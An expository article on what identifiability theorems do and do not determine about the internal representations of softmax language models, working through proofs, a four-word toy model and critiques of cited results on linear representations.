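# What identifiability theorems leave undetermined about meaning in language models

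## Background: models that predict the same text with different internal coordinates

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the text so far, most current models output a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. To do this, the model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and much of the research on how such models work consists of working out what those vectors mean. Identifiability theory, a branch of statistics, concerns how much of a model's interior is determined by its predictions. For the common type of language model, the predictions determine the vectors only up to a change of coordinates, so two models can assign the same probability to every word in every context and still have different vectors for "king".

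The practice of reading meaning from vectors owes much to a 2013 finding, which Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues observed that in the word vectors of a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". This suggests that there is a single direction for gender, and that adding it to the vector for "king" gives a vector near "queen". The pattern proved inconsistent. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, gave the right answer for 75% of the analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one. Even so, the general idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in a vector space spread under the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447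 in 2025.

### From a context to a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here x is the context (the tokens so far) and y is a candidate next token. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) defines a next-token predictor as a pair of functions. The embedding f turns the context into a vector f(x) of d numbers, and the unembedding g gives each token a vector g(y) of the same length. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, f(x) is the hidden state of the final layer (*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, 2026), and computing it uses all the earlier layers. The unembedding is much simpler, typically a look-up table with one entry per token.

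To score a token, the model multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. This dot product, f(x)·g(y), is the token's logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′ in the vocabulary.

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to one. If the context x is "He is the", a good model gives f(x) a higher dot product with g(king) than with, say, g(queen). Training adjusts f and g to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text, and the training objective depends on f and g only through their dot products.

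Many models have this form. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, include GPT-2, GPT-3 and several image models among them. But the form covers only the last representation before the output. Lee and colleagues object to the common practice of citing theorems about this layer to support claims about the middle layers, where much interpretability work takes place.

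Softmax also allows a small freedom in the logits. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) also proves the converse, that two sets of logits giving the same probabilities differ only by one constant per context. So adding a fixed vector c to all the token vectors changes every logit in context x by f(x)·c and leaves the probabilities the same. Theorists usually remove this freedom by convention. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, centre the token vectors so that they sum to zero, while Marconato and colleagues subtract the vector of an arbitrarily chosen "pivot" token from all the others. The choice between the two does not affect anything below.

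### Identifiability, transformation classes and invariants

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) imagine two language models that produce identical outputs on all inputs, though their architectures, starting weights and trained weights may differ in any way. They ask what the models' internals must have in common.

In classical statistics, a model with parameters θ is identifiable if equal predictions imply equal parameters, meaning that whenever p_θ = p_θ*, then θ = θ*. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense. The simplest reason, given by Roeder and colleagues, is that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the parameters without changing what the network computes.

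The theory therefore uses a weaker condition. A model is identifiable *up to an equivalence relation* if any two sets of parameters that give equal predictions stand in that relation, even if they are not equal. An equivalence relation sorts models into groups, called *equivalence classes*, whose members count as the same for the purpose at hand. In the cases relevant here, a set of maps called the *transformation class* defines the relation. Two models are equivalent if some map in the set carries the representations of one onto those of the other. An *invariant* is a property that all members of an equivalence class share.

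Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Multiplying a Celsius reading by 1.8 and adding 32 gives the Fahrenheit reading. "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" may be true on one scale and false on the other, so it is not an invariant, but "The temperature rose twice as much today as yesterday" has the same truth value on both. Marconato and colleagues draw a similar comparison with the principle of covariance in physics, which holds that physical laws should be expressible without reference to any particular coordinate system.

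The size of the transformation class matters because an invariant must stay the same under every map in the class. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete without a stated class. They also set a lower limit on the class. If a change of parameters alters some quantity but leaves the model's function unchanged, that quantity is a property of the particular parameters, not of the function.

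Four kinds of map recur in the theorems. Their effects are easy to see on the point (2,1):

- A permutation reorders the axes, so (2,1) becomes (1,2). The numbers stay the same and only their places change.
- An orthogonal map rotates or mirrors the whole space. A quarter turn sends (2,1) to (−1,2). All lengths and angles stay as they were.
- An invertible linear map multiplies each vector by a matrix that has an inverse. It can stretch the space and shear it, so that a square becomes a slanted parallelogram, but it holds the origin in place and never merges two points into one.
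- An affine map, in the invertible form meant here, is an invertible linear map followed by a shift, which moves the origin too.

Each kind includes the ones above it, since every permutation is orthogonal, every orthogonal map is linear, and every linear map is affine with a shift of zero. The step from orthogonal to linear maps is large. For example, *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) proposes a measure of distance between hidden states that is unchanged by any orthogonal change of coordinates but can change under a general linear one, while the centred logits are unchanged by both.

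### Four words in two dimensions

A toy model with four tokens and two dimensions can illustrate the freedom to change internal coordinates without changing predictions. Its token vectors are g(king) = (1,1), g(queen) = (1,−1), g(man) = (−1,1) and g(woman) = (−1,−1), and one context has the vector f = (2,1). In that context, the logit of "king" is 2×1 + 1×1 = 3. The logits of "queen", "man" and "woman" are 1, −1 and −3, and softmax turns the four logits into probabilities of about 86.5%, 11.7%, 1.6% and 0.2%.

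We now apply the matrix M = [[1,1],[0,1]], written row by row, to f. M is a shear that adds the second coordinate to the first and leaves the second unchanged, so f becomes f′ = (3,1). If the token vectors stayed the same, the logits would change to 4, 2, −2 and −4, and the predictions would change too. To keep the predictions the same, we multiply the token vectors by the inverse transpose of M, written M⁻ᵀ, which we get by inverting M and then swapping its rows and columns. Here M⁻ᵀ = [[1,0],[−1,1]], which subtracts the first coordinate from the second.

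| Token | g | Logit with f = (2,1) | g′ | Logit with f′ = (3,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1,1) | 3 | (1,0) | 3 |
| queen | (1,−1) | 1 | (1,−2) | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| man | (−1,1) | −1 | (−1,2) | −3 + 2 = −1 |
| woman | (−1,−1) | −3 | (−1,0) | −3 |

The logits agree, and therefore so do the probabilities. Nothing depends on the choice of context. A second context with f = (−1,2) has logits 1, −3, 3 and −1 and so favours "man". The same shear takes it to (1,2), whose dot products with the new token vectors are again 1, −3, 3 and −1. The general reason takes one line of algebra:

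(Mf)·(M⁻ᵀg) = fᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀg = fᵀg = f·g.

The matrix and its inverse cancel for any f and g and any invertible M. There are infinitely many such matrices, so the toy model has infinitely many copies that make exactly the same predictions. (An orthogonal M equals its own inverse transpose, so contexts and tokens undergo the same rotation or reflection.) The next section proves that, under a mild condition on the vectors, models with the same predictions can differ only by these linear changes and a common shift of the token vectors.

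Some models also add a bias to each token's logit. Lee and Kondor show that in these models one can also shift all the context vectors by the same amount without changing the logits, provided the biases are adjusted to match. For example, moving f from (2,1) to (2,2) raises the logits of "king" and "man" by one and lowers those of "queen" and "woman" by one. Biases of −1 for the first pair and +1 for the second restore the old values in every context. The transformation class for the embeddings is therefore affine and not just linear when a model has biases.

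Physicists call this kind of redundancy a gauge freedom, and several recent papers borrow the word. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, states the cancellation above as a theorem on the "unembedding gauge", provided that the unembedding changes along with the hidden state. Other papers use the freedom. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) places contexts and tokens in one shared space by subtracting a constant vector from every token vector, applying a matrix to the result, and applying the matrix's inverse transpose to the contexts. These changes leave the predictions the same.

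The operation also works on trained networks. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then multiplied its hidden representation by an invertible matrix and put the inverse into the final classifier. All the predictions stayed the same, and no logit changed by more than about 0.000015, which is rounding error, but the cosine similarities between hidden states changed. A convolutional network trained on small photographs gave the same result. Both networks are image classifiers, but the algebra of their final layer is the same as that given above.

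Cain's second network is a deliberate copy of the first, but separately trained models almost never produce exactly the same probabilities, even when they learn from the same data, as Nielsen and colleagues point out. How far the exact result applies to such models is therefore partly an empirical question. Roeder and colleagues trained two word-embedding models with two-dimensional representations on the same corpus. The two sets of points looked different, but a single fitted linear map approximately aligned them. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared ten independently trained language models. Distances between the models' next-token distributions, which do not depend on internal coordinates, ranked pairs of contexts similarly across models, with a mean rank correlation of 0.88. For distances between last-layer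 activations, which do depend on coordinates, the mean correlation was 0.61. This is still well above zero, so training seems to push models towards somewhat similar geometries even where their predictions do not require it.

The conclusions someone might draw from the toy model depend on which version they examine. In the original, the first coordinate is positive for the royal words and negative for the common ones, and the second is positive for the male words and negative for the female ones, so they might report that the model has a royalty axis and a gender axis. In the copy, the first coordinate still separates royal from common, but the second is 0 for "king", −2 for "queen", 2 for "man" and 0 for "woman". Because "king" and "woman" now share a value, the second coordinate no longer separates male from female. However, the difference between "king" and "queen" equals the difference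 between "man" and "woman" in both versions.

Even that equality does not determine a meaning. The pair "king" and "queen" can represent a change of gender, but *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that it can equally represent the step from words beginning with k to words beginning with q, or neighbouring cards in a deck. Adding "man" and "woman" narrows the options, but only for a human reader who already knows what the four words mean. The two models give the same probabilities in every context, so no amount of text could favour one set of vectors over the other. This leaves open which statements about those vectors are statements about meaning.

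## The theorem that equal predictions imply linearly related representations

The shear in the toy model changed every vector without changing any prediction. Roeder and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, nonlinear changes, such as bending the space of context vectors or swapping two distant regions of it, cannot do the same. Under that condition, if two next-token predictors share a vocabulary and a number of dimensions, and give every token the same probability in every context, then a single invertible matrix maps the context vectors of one onto those of the other. The theorem compares models only with each other, not with any hidden variables that may have produced the text. Its short proof adapts earlier work on nonlinear independent component analysis, a family of methods for recovering signals from their mixtures.

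### The proof

Call the two models (f, g) and (f′, g′), let d be the number of dimensions, and choose any token y₀ as a pivot. The model (f, g) satisfies the *diversity condition* if its context vectors f(x) span the whole d-dimensional space and its token differences g(y) − g(y₀) span it too. (Vectors span a space when every point in it is a weighted sum of them.) Suppose that (f, g) satisfies this condition and that both models give the same probabilities. Then there is an invertible matrix M such that, for every context x and token y,

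f′(x) = M f(x) and g′(y) − g′(y₀) = M⁻ᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)).

The main obstacle is the denominator of the softmax, which mixes the vectors of all the tokens. Within one context, however, every token has the same denominator, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another:

p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / exp(f(x)·g(y₀)).

The models agree on both probabilities and therefore on their ratio. Taking logarithms removes the exponentials and leaves

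f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

There is one such equation for every token. Because the token differences of (f, g) span the space, d of them must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Write these d differences side by side as the columns of a square matrix L, and write the second model's differences for the same tokens as the columns of L′. The d equations then become one:

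Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

L has an inverse because its columns are independent. Roeder and colleagues assume that L′ has one as well, but this follows from the rest. The equation implies f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ f′(x). If L′ had no inverse, the right-hand side could only produce vectors in some smaller subspace, whereas the vectors f(x) span the whole space. So L′ is invertible, and

f′(x) = L′⁻ᵀLᵀ f(x) = M f(x), where M = (L L′⁻¹)ᵀ.

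L and L′ contain only token vectors, so M is the same for every context. The relation between f and f′ is therefore linear, however complicated the networks that compute them.

The token vectors take one more step. Putting M f(x) in place of f′(x) in the logarithmic equation gives

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f(x)·Mᵀ(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Two vectors that have the same dot product with every member of a spanning set are equal. Hence g(y) − g(y₀) = Mᵀ(g′(y) − g′(y₀)), and multiplying by M⁻ᵀ completes the proof.

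In the toy model, with "woman" as the pivot, the differences for "queen" and "man" are (2,0) and (0,2) in the original and (2,−2) and (0,2) in the sheared copy. In the context with f = (2,1), the logit of "queen" exceeds that of "woman" by 4, and the logit of "man" exceeds it by 2. The copy must reproduce these logit differences, so its context vector (u,v) must satisfy 2u − 2v = 4 and 2v = 2. The only solution is (3,1), which is the vector the shear produced. In matrix form, L = [[2,0],[0,2]] and L′ = [[2,0],[−2,2]], and the formula for M gives the shear [[1,1],[0,1]].

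Roeder and colleagues derive the correct formula, but the next line of their paper defines the matrix as L L′⁻¹, without the transpose. In the toy model that matrix is [[1,0],[1,1]], which sends (2,1) to (2,3), so the copy's logit for "king" would be 2 instead of 3. The error doesn't affect the theorem, because the transpose of an invertible matrix is also invertible. Later statements by Marconato and colleagues place the transposes correctly.

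### When the vectors do not span the space

The diversity condition requires at least d + 1 tokens, one for the pivot and d for the differences. Language models have many more than this. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. A large vocabulary does not guarantee that the differences span the space, but Roeder and colleagues argue that the chance of failure is zero for randomly initialised weights. An image classifier with ten classes and a hundred dimensions always fails the condition, because ten token vectors have at most nine independent differences.

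Marconato and colleagues give a small example of what goes wrong. Three tokens have the vectors (1,0), (1,1) and (1,−1). Their differences all lie on the vertical axis, so the first coordinate of a context vector adds the same amount to all three logits and doesn't affect the probabilities. The contexts (2,1) and (7,1) have logits 2, 3, 1 and 7, 8, 6, and both give probabilities of about 24%, 67% and 9%. Marconato and colleagues add a cosine wave to the first coordinate, which turns a straight segment of context vectors into a wavy curve. The predictions are identical, but no linear map relates the two sets of vectors.

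### Where "affine" comes in

Some papers describe the remaining freedom as linear and others as affine. The difference comes from two kinds of shift, one for tokens and one for contexts.

Adding a constant vector to every g(y) changes no probability, so the theorem concerns differences between token vectors. The token vectors themselves are related by g′(y) = M⁻ᵀg(y) + c, with the same c for every token. In an appendix, Roeder and colleagues omit this constant and conclude that a matrix alone relates the two sets of token vectors. The toy model is a counterexample. Its vectors for "king" and "woman" sum to zero, and the sum stays zero after multiplication by any matrix. If we add (1,0) to all four token vectors, the predictions stay the same but the sum becomes (2,0). The constant disappears only if the token vectors of both models satisfy a convention such as centring.

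The context vectors have no such freedom in a model without token biases. In such a model, a context with f(x) = 0 gives every token the same logit and so the same probability. Since M sends zero to zero, every equivalent model also places that context at the origin.

Free biases remove this fixed point because they can cancel a shift of the context vectors. Replacing f with f + a and each token's bias b(y) with b(y) − a·g(y) leaves every logit unchanged.

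To find out whether biases allow anything else, we can repeat the proof with a second subtraction. Comparing each token with the pivot y₀ removes the denominator, and comparing each context with a reference context x₀ removes the biases. What remains is

(f(x) − f(x₀))·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = (f′(x) − f′(x₀))·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

If the differences f(x) − f(x₀) span the space, the earlier argument applies to them and gives f′(x) = M f(x) + a, where a = f′(x₀) − M f(x₀). The context vectors are thus determined only up to an affine map.

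Roeder and colleagues keep the word "linear" for models with biases by treating the bias as an extra coordinate. They append a 1 to every context vector and b(y) to every token vector, so that the ordinary dot product includes the bias. The theorem then holds in d + 1 dimensions. Because the coordinate appended to the context vectors must equal 1 in both models, a linear map between these extended vectors is equivalent to an affine map on the other d coordinates.

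### Models with different numbers of dimensions

The theorem cannot compare a 768-dimensional model with one that has more dimensions. Marconato and colleagues removed both this restriction and the diversity condition by separating the parts of the vectors that affect predictions from the parts that don't.

Let F be the span of the context vectors and G the span of the token differences. Projecting a vector onto a subspace means replacing it with the nearest point in that subspace. Projecting all of G onto F gives a subspace U of F, and projecting all of F onto G gives a subspace V of G. Marconato and colleagues prove that the dot product of a context vector with a token difference depends only on the context vector's projection onto U and the token difference's projection onto V. U and V have the same number of dimensions, which they call the model's *effective complexity*. For example,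 if the context vectors of a three-dimensional model span the first and second axes, and its token differences span the first and third, only the first axis contributes to predictions, so the effective complexity is one.

Two models are *extended-linearly equivalent* if they have the same effective complexity, if invertible linear maps relate their context vectors within U and their token differences within V, and if these two maps together preserve the dot products. The extended theorem is that two models with the same vocabulary make the same predictions exactly when they are equivalent in this sense, whatever their dimensions.

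Effective complexity therefore depends only on a model's predictions. To compute it, we could make a table with a row for each context and a column for each token, fill it with the logarithms of p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x), and find the table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows. A model that satisfies the diversity condition has an effective complexity equal to its number of dimensions, so two models with different numbers of dimensions cannot make exactly the same predictions if both satisfy the condition.

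The theorem does not constrain the parts of the representations outside U and V. We can give the toy model a third dimension by adding a third coordinate of 0 to every token vector and the number of words in the context to every context vector. The predictions stay the same because the new context coordinate is always multiplied by zero. A researcher could read the length of the context from this coordinate, but would be wrong to conclude that every model with these predictions represents length that way. The coordinate could equally hold the square of the length, or random numbers.

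The extended theorem still assumes exactly equal predictions. Marconato and colleagues note that two trained models would satisfy this assumption if both had enough capacity to represent the true distribution of text and training found the best solution for each. But the researchers doubt that real models can represent that distribution. A softmax gives every token some probability, so these models assign a positive probability to every string, but some strings presumably never occur in text.

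### Relational linearity is a property of all equivalent models or none

Researchers usually find linear patterns by examining one model at a time. Marconato and colleagues used their theorem to work out when such a pattern must exist in every other model that makes the same predictions. Their main case is *relational linearity*. It refines a 2001 idea from Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton, who represented things as vectors and the relations between them as matrices.

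Take a text s, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and a query q, such as "What is the written language?". The model can compute a vector f(s) for the text alone and a vector f(s,q) for the text followed by the query. The query is relationally linear if an affine map turns the first vector into the second for every text s:

f(s,q) = R f(s) + r,

where the matrix R and the vector r depend on the query but not on the text. The full definition is less demanding. It requires the equation to hold only after projection onto a chosen subspace Γ of the token differences, for instance one that contains the differences between names of languages.

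When the diversity condition holds and the models have the same dimension, it is easy to see why equivalent models share the property. If f′(x) = M f(x), then

f′(s,q) = M(R f(s) + r) = (M R M⁻¹) f′(s) + M r.

The second model's map has a different matrix and vector, but it is also affine. The same is true if biases allow a shift of the context vectors, since composing affine maps gives another affine map. Without the diversity condition, the theorem also requires that Γ lie inside V and that the directions of f(s) that R uses to compute the projection onto Γ lie inside U. The property then holds either in all models with the same predictions or in none.

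This has a consequence for linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's vectors to detect some feature of the input. Suppose the query "Is the text written in English?" is relationally linear and Γ contains the difference between the vectors for "yes" and "no". Then a linear probe on f(s) can reproduce the relative probabilities that the model would give to "yes" and "no" after the query. Under the same conditions as before, such a probe must exist for every equivalent model, though its weights will differ.

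The theorem does not show that any particular query is relationally linear in any particular model. Someone has to establish that by experiment, and the definition requires the equation to hold exactly for all texts. The theorem does imply that a successful result would describe the predicted distribution, not just the model the experimenter examined.

### The puzzle of parallel vectors

Parallel differences, such as "easy" minus "easiest" and "lucky" minus "luckiest", are the best-known linear pattern, and here the guarantee is weaker. Marconato and colleagues prove that two token differences are parallel within V exactly when the log-ratios of the two pairs are proportional in every context:

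log [p(easy | x) / p(easiest | x)] = β · log [p(lucky | x) / p(luckiest | x)],

with a nonzero constant β that does not depend on x. Parallelism within V is therefore a fact about predictions, and all equivalent models share it. But the components of the token differences outside V may point anywhere.

The pattern can disappear in a three-dimensional version of the toy model. In this version, every context vector has a third coordinate of 0, and "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" have third coordinates of 5, 0, 0 and 1. The predictions do not change, but "king" minus "queen" is now (0,2,5) and "man" minus "woman" is (0,2,−1). These differences are still parallel in the first two coordinates, but not in the full space.

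This makes the published evidence somewhat surprising. Many studies show parallel vectors using principal component analysis, which plots vectors along the directions in which they vary most. Large, irregular components outside the subspaces that affect predictions would dominate such a plot and hide the parallelism. Marconato and colleagues infer that these components are small in the models where the plots show parallelism, although equal predictions alone do not require them to be.

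They offer two possible explanations. The designers of a model may choose a number of dimensions for which the diversity condition holds, in which case nothing lies outside the subspaces and full parallelism is a shared property. Or the architecture and the training algorithm may tend to produce models with little irrelevant variation. The size of modern vocabularies makes the first explanation plausible, but that explanation may not be enough. A direction can satisfy the diversity condition while contributing almost nothing to the logits, and large distortions along it would then barely change the model's predictions. Training therefore seems likely to have some influence even in models to which the simpler theorem applies.

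### Tests on trained models

Roeder and colleagues also ran an early test on language models. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each of the four published sizes of GPT-2 and recorded the vectors at the last layer and at three earlier ones. They compared pairs of models using SVCCA, which reduces each set of vectors to its directions of greatest variation (they tried 16, 64, 256 and 768 directions), then finds the linear combinations of the two sets that correlate most strongly. An average correlation of 1 means that the reduced sets are linear transformations of each other. Averaged over all pairs of models, the correlation was much higher at the last layer than at the earlier ones.

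The greater similarity of the last layer is consistent with the theorem, which covers only that layer, but it is weak evidence that the theorem is relevant. The four models have different dimensions and make different predictions, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. The last layer might also be the most similar simply because it is closest to an output that all four models learned to match.

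Nearly equal predictions imply nearly linearly related representations only under some measures of closeness. Nielsen and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference between distributions that underlies ordinary training, while their context vectors remain far from linearly related. This is because the divergence gives little weight to improbable tokens, whose log-ratios still matter in the proof. In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues proved that closeness in logits does guarantee a nearly linear relation, and tested the difference by training image classifiers to imitate a bird classifier. Imitators trained to minimise the divergence identified 93% of the birds correctly, but linear probes on their vectors recovered attributes such as crest colour only 6% of the time, compared with 72% to 75% for imitators trained to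 match the logits.

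## Agreement between models and recovery of the hidden causes of text

The linear theorem compares one model with another, but people who cite it often want to know whether a model's vectors match the factors that produced the text, such as its topic, its tense or the writer's mood. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two guarantees in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. A type of model is *statistically identifiable* if separate training runs yield the same representations, up to some class of transformations. It is *structurally identifiable* if the representations match the true hidden variables, again up to some class of transformations.

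Let f and f′ be the representations of any two models that reach the lowest possible training loss, and let u(x) be the value of the hidden variables behind the text x. Statistical identifiability requires a map h in the class such that f(x) = h(f′(x)) for all x. Structural identifiability requires a map h such that h(f(x)) = u(x). Nelson and colleagues' definitions also allow a small error in both equations.

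Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, but the converse is false. The implication holds because if h maps f to u and h′ maps f′ to u, then applying h′ followed by the inverse of h maps f′ to f.

### Agreement without recovery

Suppose that royalty, gender and the weather all influence a text, but the weather doesn't affect the next word. The contexts "It is raining and he is the" and "It is sunny and he is the" then have the same next-word probabilities. Under the diversity condition, these probabilities determine the context vector once the token vectors are given, so each model gives both contexts the same vector. The models agree perfectly, but none of their final layers encodes the weather, although earlier layers may.

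Models can also agree on a distorted version of a hidden variable. Suppose u measures how cold a day is, from 0 to 2, every context reveals u, and the log-odds of "coat" over "shirt" are u³. All one-dimensional models with these predictions have f(x) = a·u³ for some nonzero number a, so they are linearly related to each other. But they give days with u = 0, 1 and 2 the values 0, a and 8a, and no linear map turns these into 0, 1 and 2.

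Proving that models recover the hidden causes of text, beyond agreeing with each other, requires assumptions about how the data arose. In *Position*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) compare this process to a renderer, a program that produces a picture from ingredients such as "car", "red" and a position. The ingredients are structurally identifiable if one can work them out from the pictures. For nonlinear renderers, this is impossible without further assumptions about the renderer or its ingredients.

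The guarantees of agreement and recovery also need different tests. Nelson and colleagues aligned the representations of two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average error, as a fraction of the width of the representation space, was 0.150 with the best rotation and 0.131 with the best linear map. These errors measure only agreement. To test recovery, the researchers used computer-generated and laboratory images whose true factors were on record, unlike those of natural text. Applying independent component analysis to an ordinary autoencoder's vectors raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65 on a measure of how far each coordinate encodes a single true factor.

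### A theorem about hidden variables

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to connect next-token predictors to the hidden causes of text. They assume that text arises from a list c of discrete hidden variables, which they call concepts. (Whether such variables deserve the name is a later question.) Each possible list of values is a *state*. The probability of a context x followed by a token y is

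p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c), where the sum runs over all states c.

The hidden variables may depend on one another in any way, but the context and the next token must be independent given the state. This is a substantial assumption because the state must then include everything in the context that bears on the next token, even the spelling of a half-finished name.

The theorem has four conditions:

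- Diversity: the token half of the diversity condition in the linear theorem, which supplies an invertible matrix L of token differences from a pivot y₀.
- Approximate invertibility: given the context and the next token together, the most probable state has probability 1 − ε, where ε is close to zero.
- Total variation: the chosen tokens carry similar information about the state. The total variation distance between p(c | y) and p(c | y₀), which is half the sum of their absolute differences, must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|.
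- Coverage: for every state c, log p(c | x, y) and log p(c | x, y₀) differ by at most δ, where δ is also close to zero.

The conclusion is that

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b,

where the brackets denote a vector with one entry per state, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. In words, the context vector is a linear mixture of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to the hidden states after reading the context.

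The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which gives, for every state c,

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

The left side does not contain c, so it stays the same when we average the right side over states with the weights p(c | y). Subtracting the corresponding equation for the pivot removes the softmax denominator and leaves

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = Σ [p(c | y) − p(c | y₀)] log p(c | x) + constant − remainder.

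The constant depends only on the tokens. The remainder is the difference between the averages of log p(c | x, y) and log p(c | x, y₀), and the last three conditions are meant to make it vanish. Let D be the matrix whose rows are the differences p(c | y) − p(c | y₀). Stacking the d equations and multiplying by L⁻ᵀ gives A = L⁻ᵀD.

The toy model with four words shows the formula at work. Let the hidden state be a combination of royal or common with male or female, and let each state produce its own word. The word then reveals the state, so ε and the remainder are both zero. With "woman" as the pivot, the formula gives

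f(x) = ½ (log [p(royal female | x) / p(common female | x)], log [p(common male | x) / p(common female | x)]).

In the context with f = (2,1), the two logarithms are 4 and 2, as they should be.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) made the same assumption about words in an earlier paper, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They used binary hidden variables and gave every combination of values its own token. They proved that certain differences between token vectors are parallel within a subspace if the odds of a variable are the same in all contexts that don't determine its value. They attributed linearity beyond this case to gradient descent, the usual training procedure. Liu and colleagues wanted to drop the assumption that a token reveals the values of the hidden variables behind it, because many combinations of hidden causes can lead to the same words.

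### A problem with the conditions

Their replacement conditions are hard to reconcile with the purpose of the theorem. By Bayes' rule, the difference that the coverage condition limits is

log [p(y | c) / p(y₀ | c)] − log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)].

If this is at most δ for every state, all states give the two tokens nearly the same odds. The context affects the next token only through the state, so the odds must also be nearly the same in every context. Under the diversity condition, these odds determine f(x). With fixed token vectors, f(x) therefore approaches the same vector for all contexts as δ goes to zero, leaving no variation in f(x) for the hidden variables to explain.

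Liu and colleagues describe the condition more loosely, as applying to the states relevant to a given context and token. That version would be weaker, but their proof uses the bound in an average over all the states that are possible given y₀. The exact case, ε = 0, is also narrower than it looks, because the average contains logarithms of zero if a token determines the state only with the help of the context. This problem doesn't arise in the toy model because each word determines the state alone, which makes the total variation distance between words as large as possible. The theorem's approximate form is thus weak support for the claim that language models recover hidden causes, and the claim depends more on the experiments.

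### Tests on simulated and real text

In their main simulation, Liu and colleagues generated three binary hidden variables linked in a chain, converted each state into a scrambled binary code, and trained a small network to predict one masked part of the code from the rest. They then tested whether a linear classifier could recover the hidden variables from the network's vectors. The classifier became more accurate as they used more of the 24 available observed variables, which made the hidden state easier to infer. Linear classification also worked in further runs with four to eight hidden variables and randomly generated dependencies. These results support the general idea, but a classifier can succeed even if the vectors are not linear in the log-probabilities.

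For real models, nobody knows the true hidden variables, so Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem. They took 27 contrasts from earlier work, including male and female ("actor", "actress"), English and French ("April", "avril") and singular and plural, with between 4 and 228 word pairs each. For each contrast, they computed the average difference between the paired words' vectors and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sides apart. The theory predicts that each classifier should align with its own contrast's difference vector and not with the others. A 27 × 27 table of their normalised dot products should therefore resemble the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere. They report this pattern in Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1. It persisted when they computed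 the differences from half of the pairs and trained the classifiers on the rest.

Although the split rules out an artefact of using the same words twice, it does not show that hidden causes produced the pattern. A linear classifier for two groups of vectors tends to point from one group towards the other, whatever made the groups differ, so one would expect this result wherever paired words differ by a roughly constant offset.

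Liu and colleagues also tried to check the conditions on real models. They rescaled the outputs of the 27 classifiers to sum to one and used them as a stand-in for the distribution over hidden states. The total variation distances from a reference contrast were at most 0.294, and their products with |log ε| were at most 0.086, which the researchers take as evidence that the remainder is negligible. However, the theorem needs ε to be near zero, and their value was 0.747. The products are small largely because the logarithm of a number near one is close to zero. With ε = 0.01, the largest product would be about 1.35. The researchers call 0.747 a conservative proxy and not an estimate of the true ε, but it gives no reason to think that the true ε is small.

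### What the matrix A loses

Even if the formula held exactly, the hidden states might not be readable from f(x). Reading them would require undoing A, which has one row per dimension of the model and one column per state. The number of states grows quickly with the number of hidden variables. Thirteen yes-or-no variables have 8,192 joint states, twice the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B. The log-probabilities of those states could then vary in at least 4,095 independent ways without changing f(x), even with the probabilities still summing to one.

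The toy model shows such a loss, because the formula for f(x) above leaves out the royal male state. In the context with f = (2,1), the four states have probabilities of about 86.5%, 11.7%, 1.6% and 0.2%. Probabilities of 50%, 43.3%, 5.9% and 0.8% have the same ratios among the last three states, so the matrix maps them to (2,1) as well. Here the model's predictions distinguish the two sets of probabilities, because each state has its own word and the model gives "king" a probability of 86.5%. Predictions can't do this in the same way when there are more states than tokens. For example, sixteen yes-or-no variables have 65,536 states, while GPT-2 has roughly 50,000 tokens.

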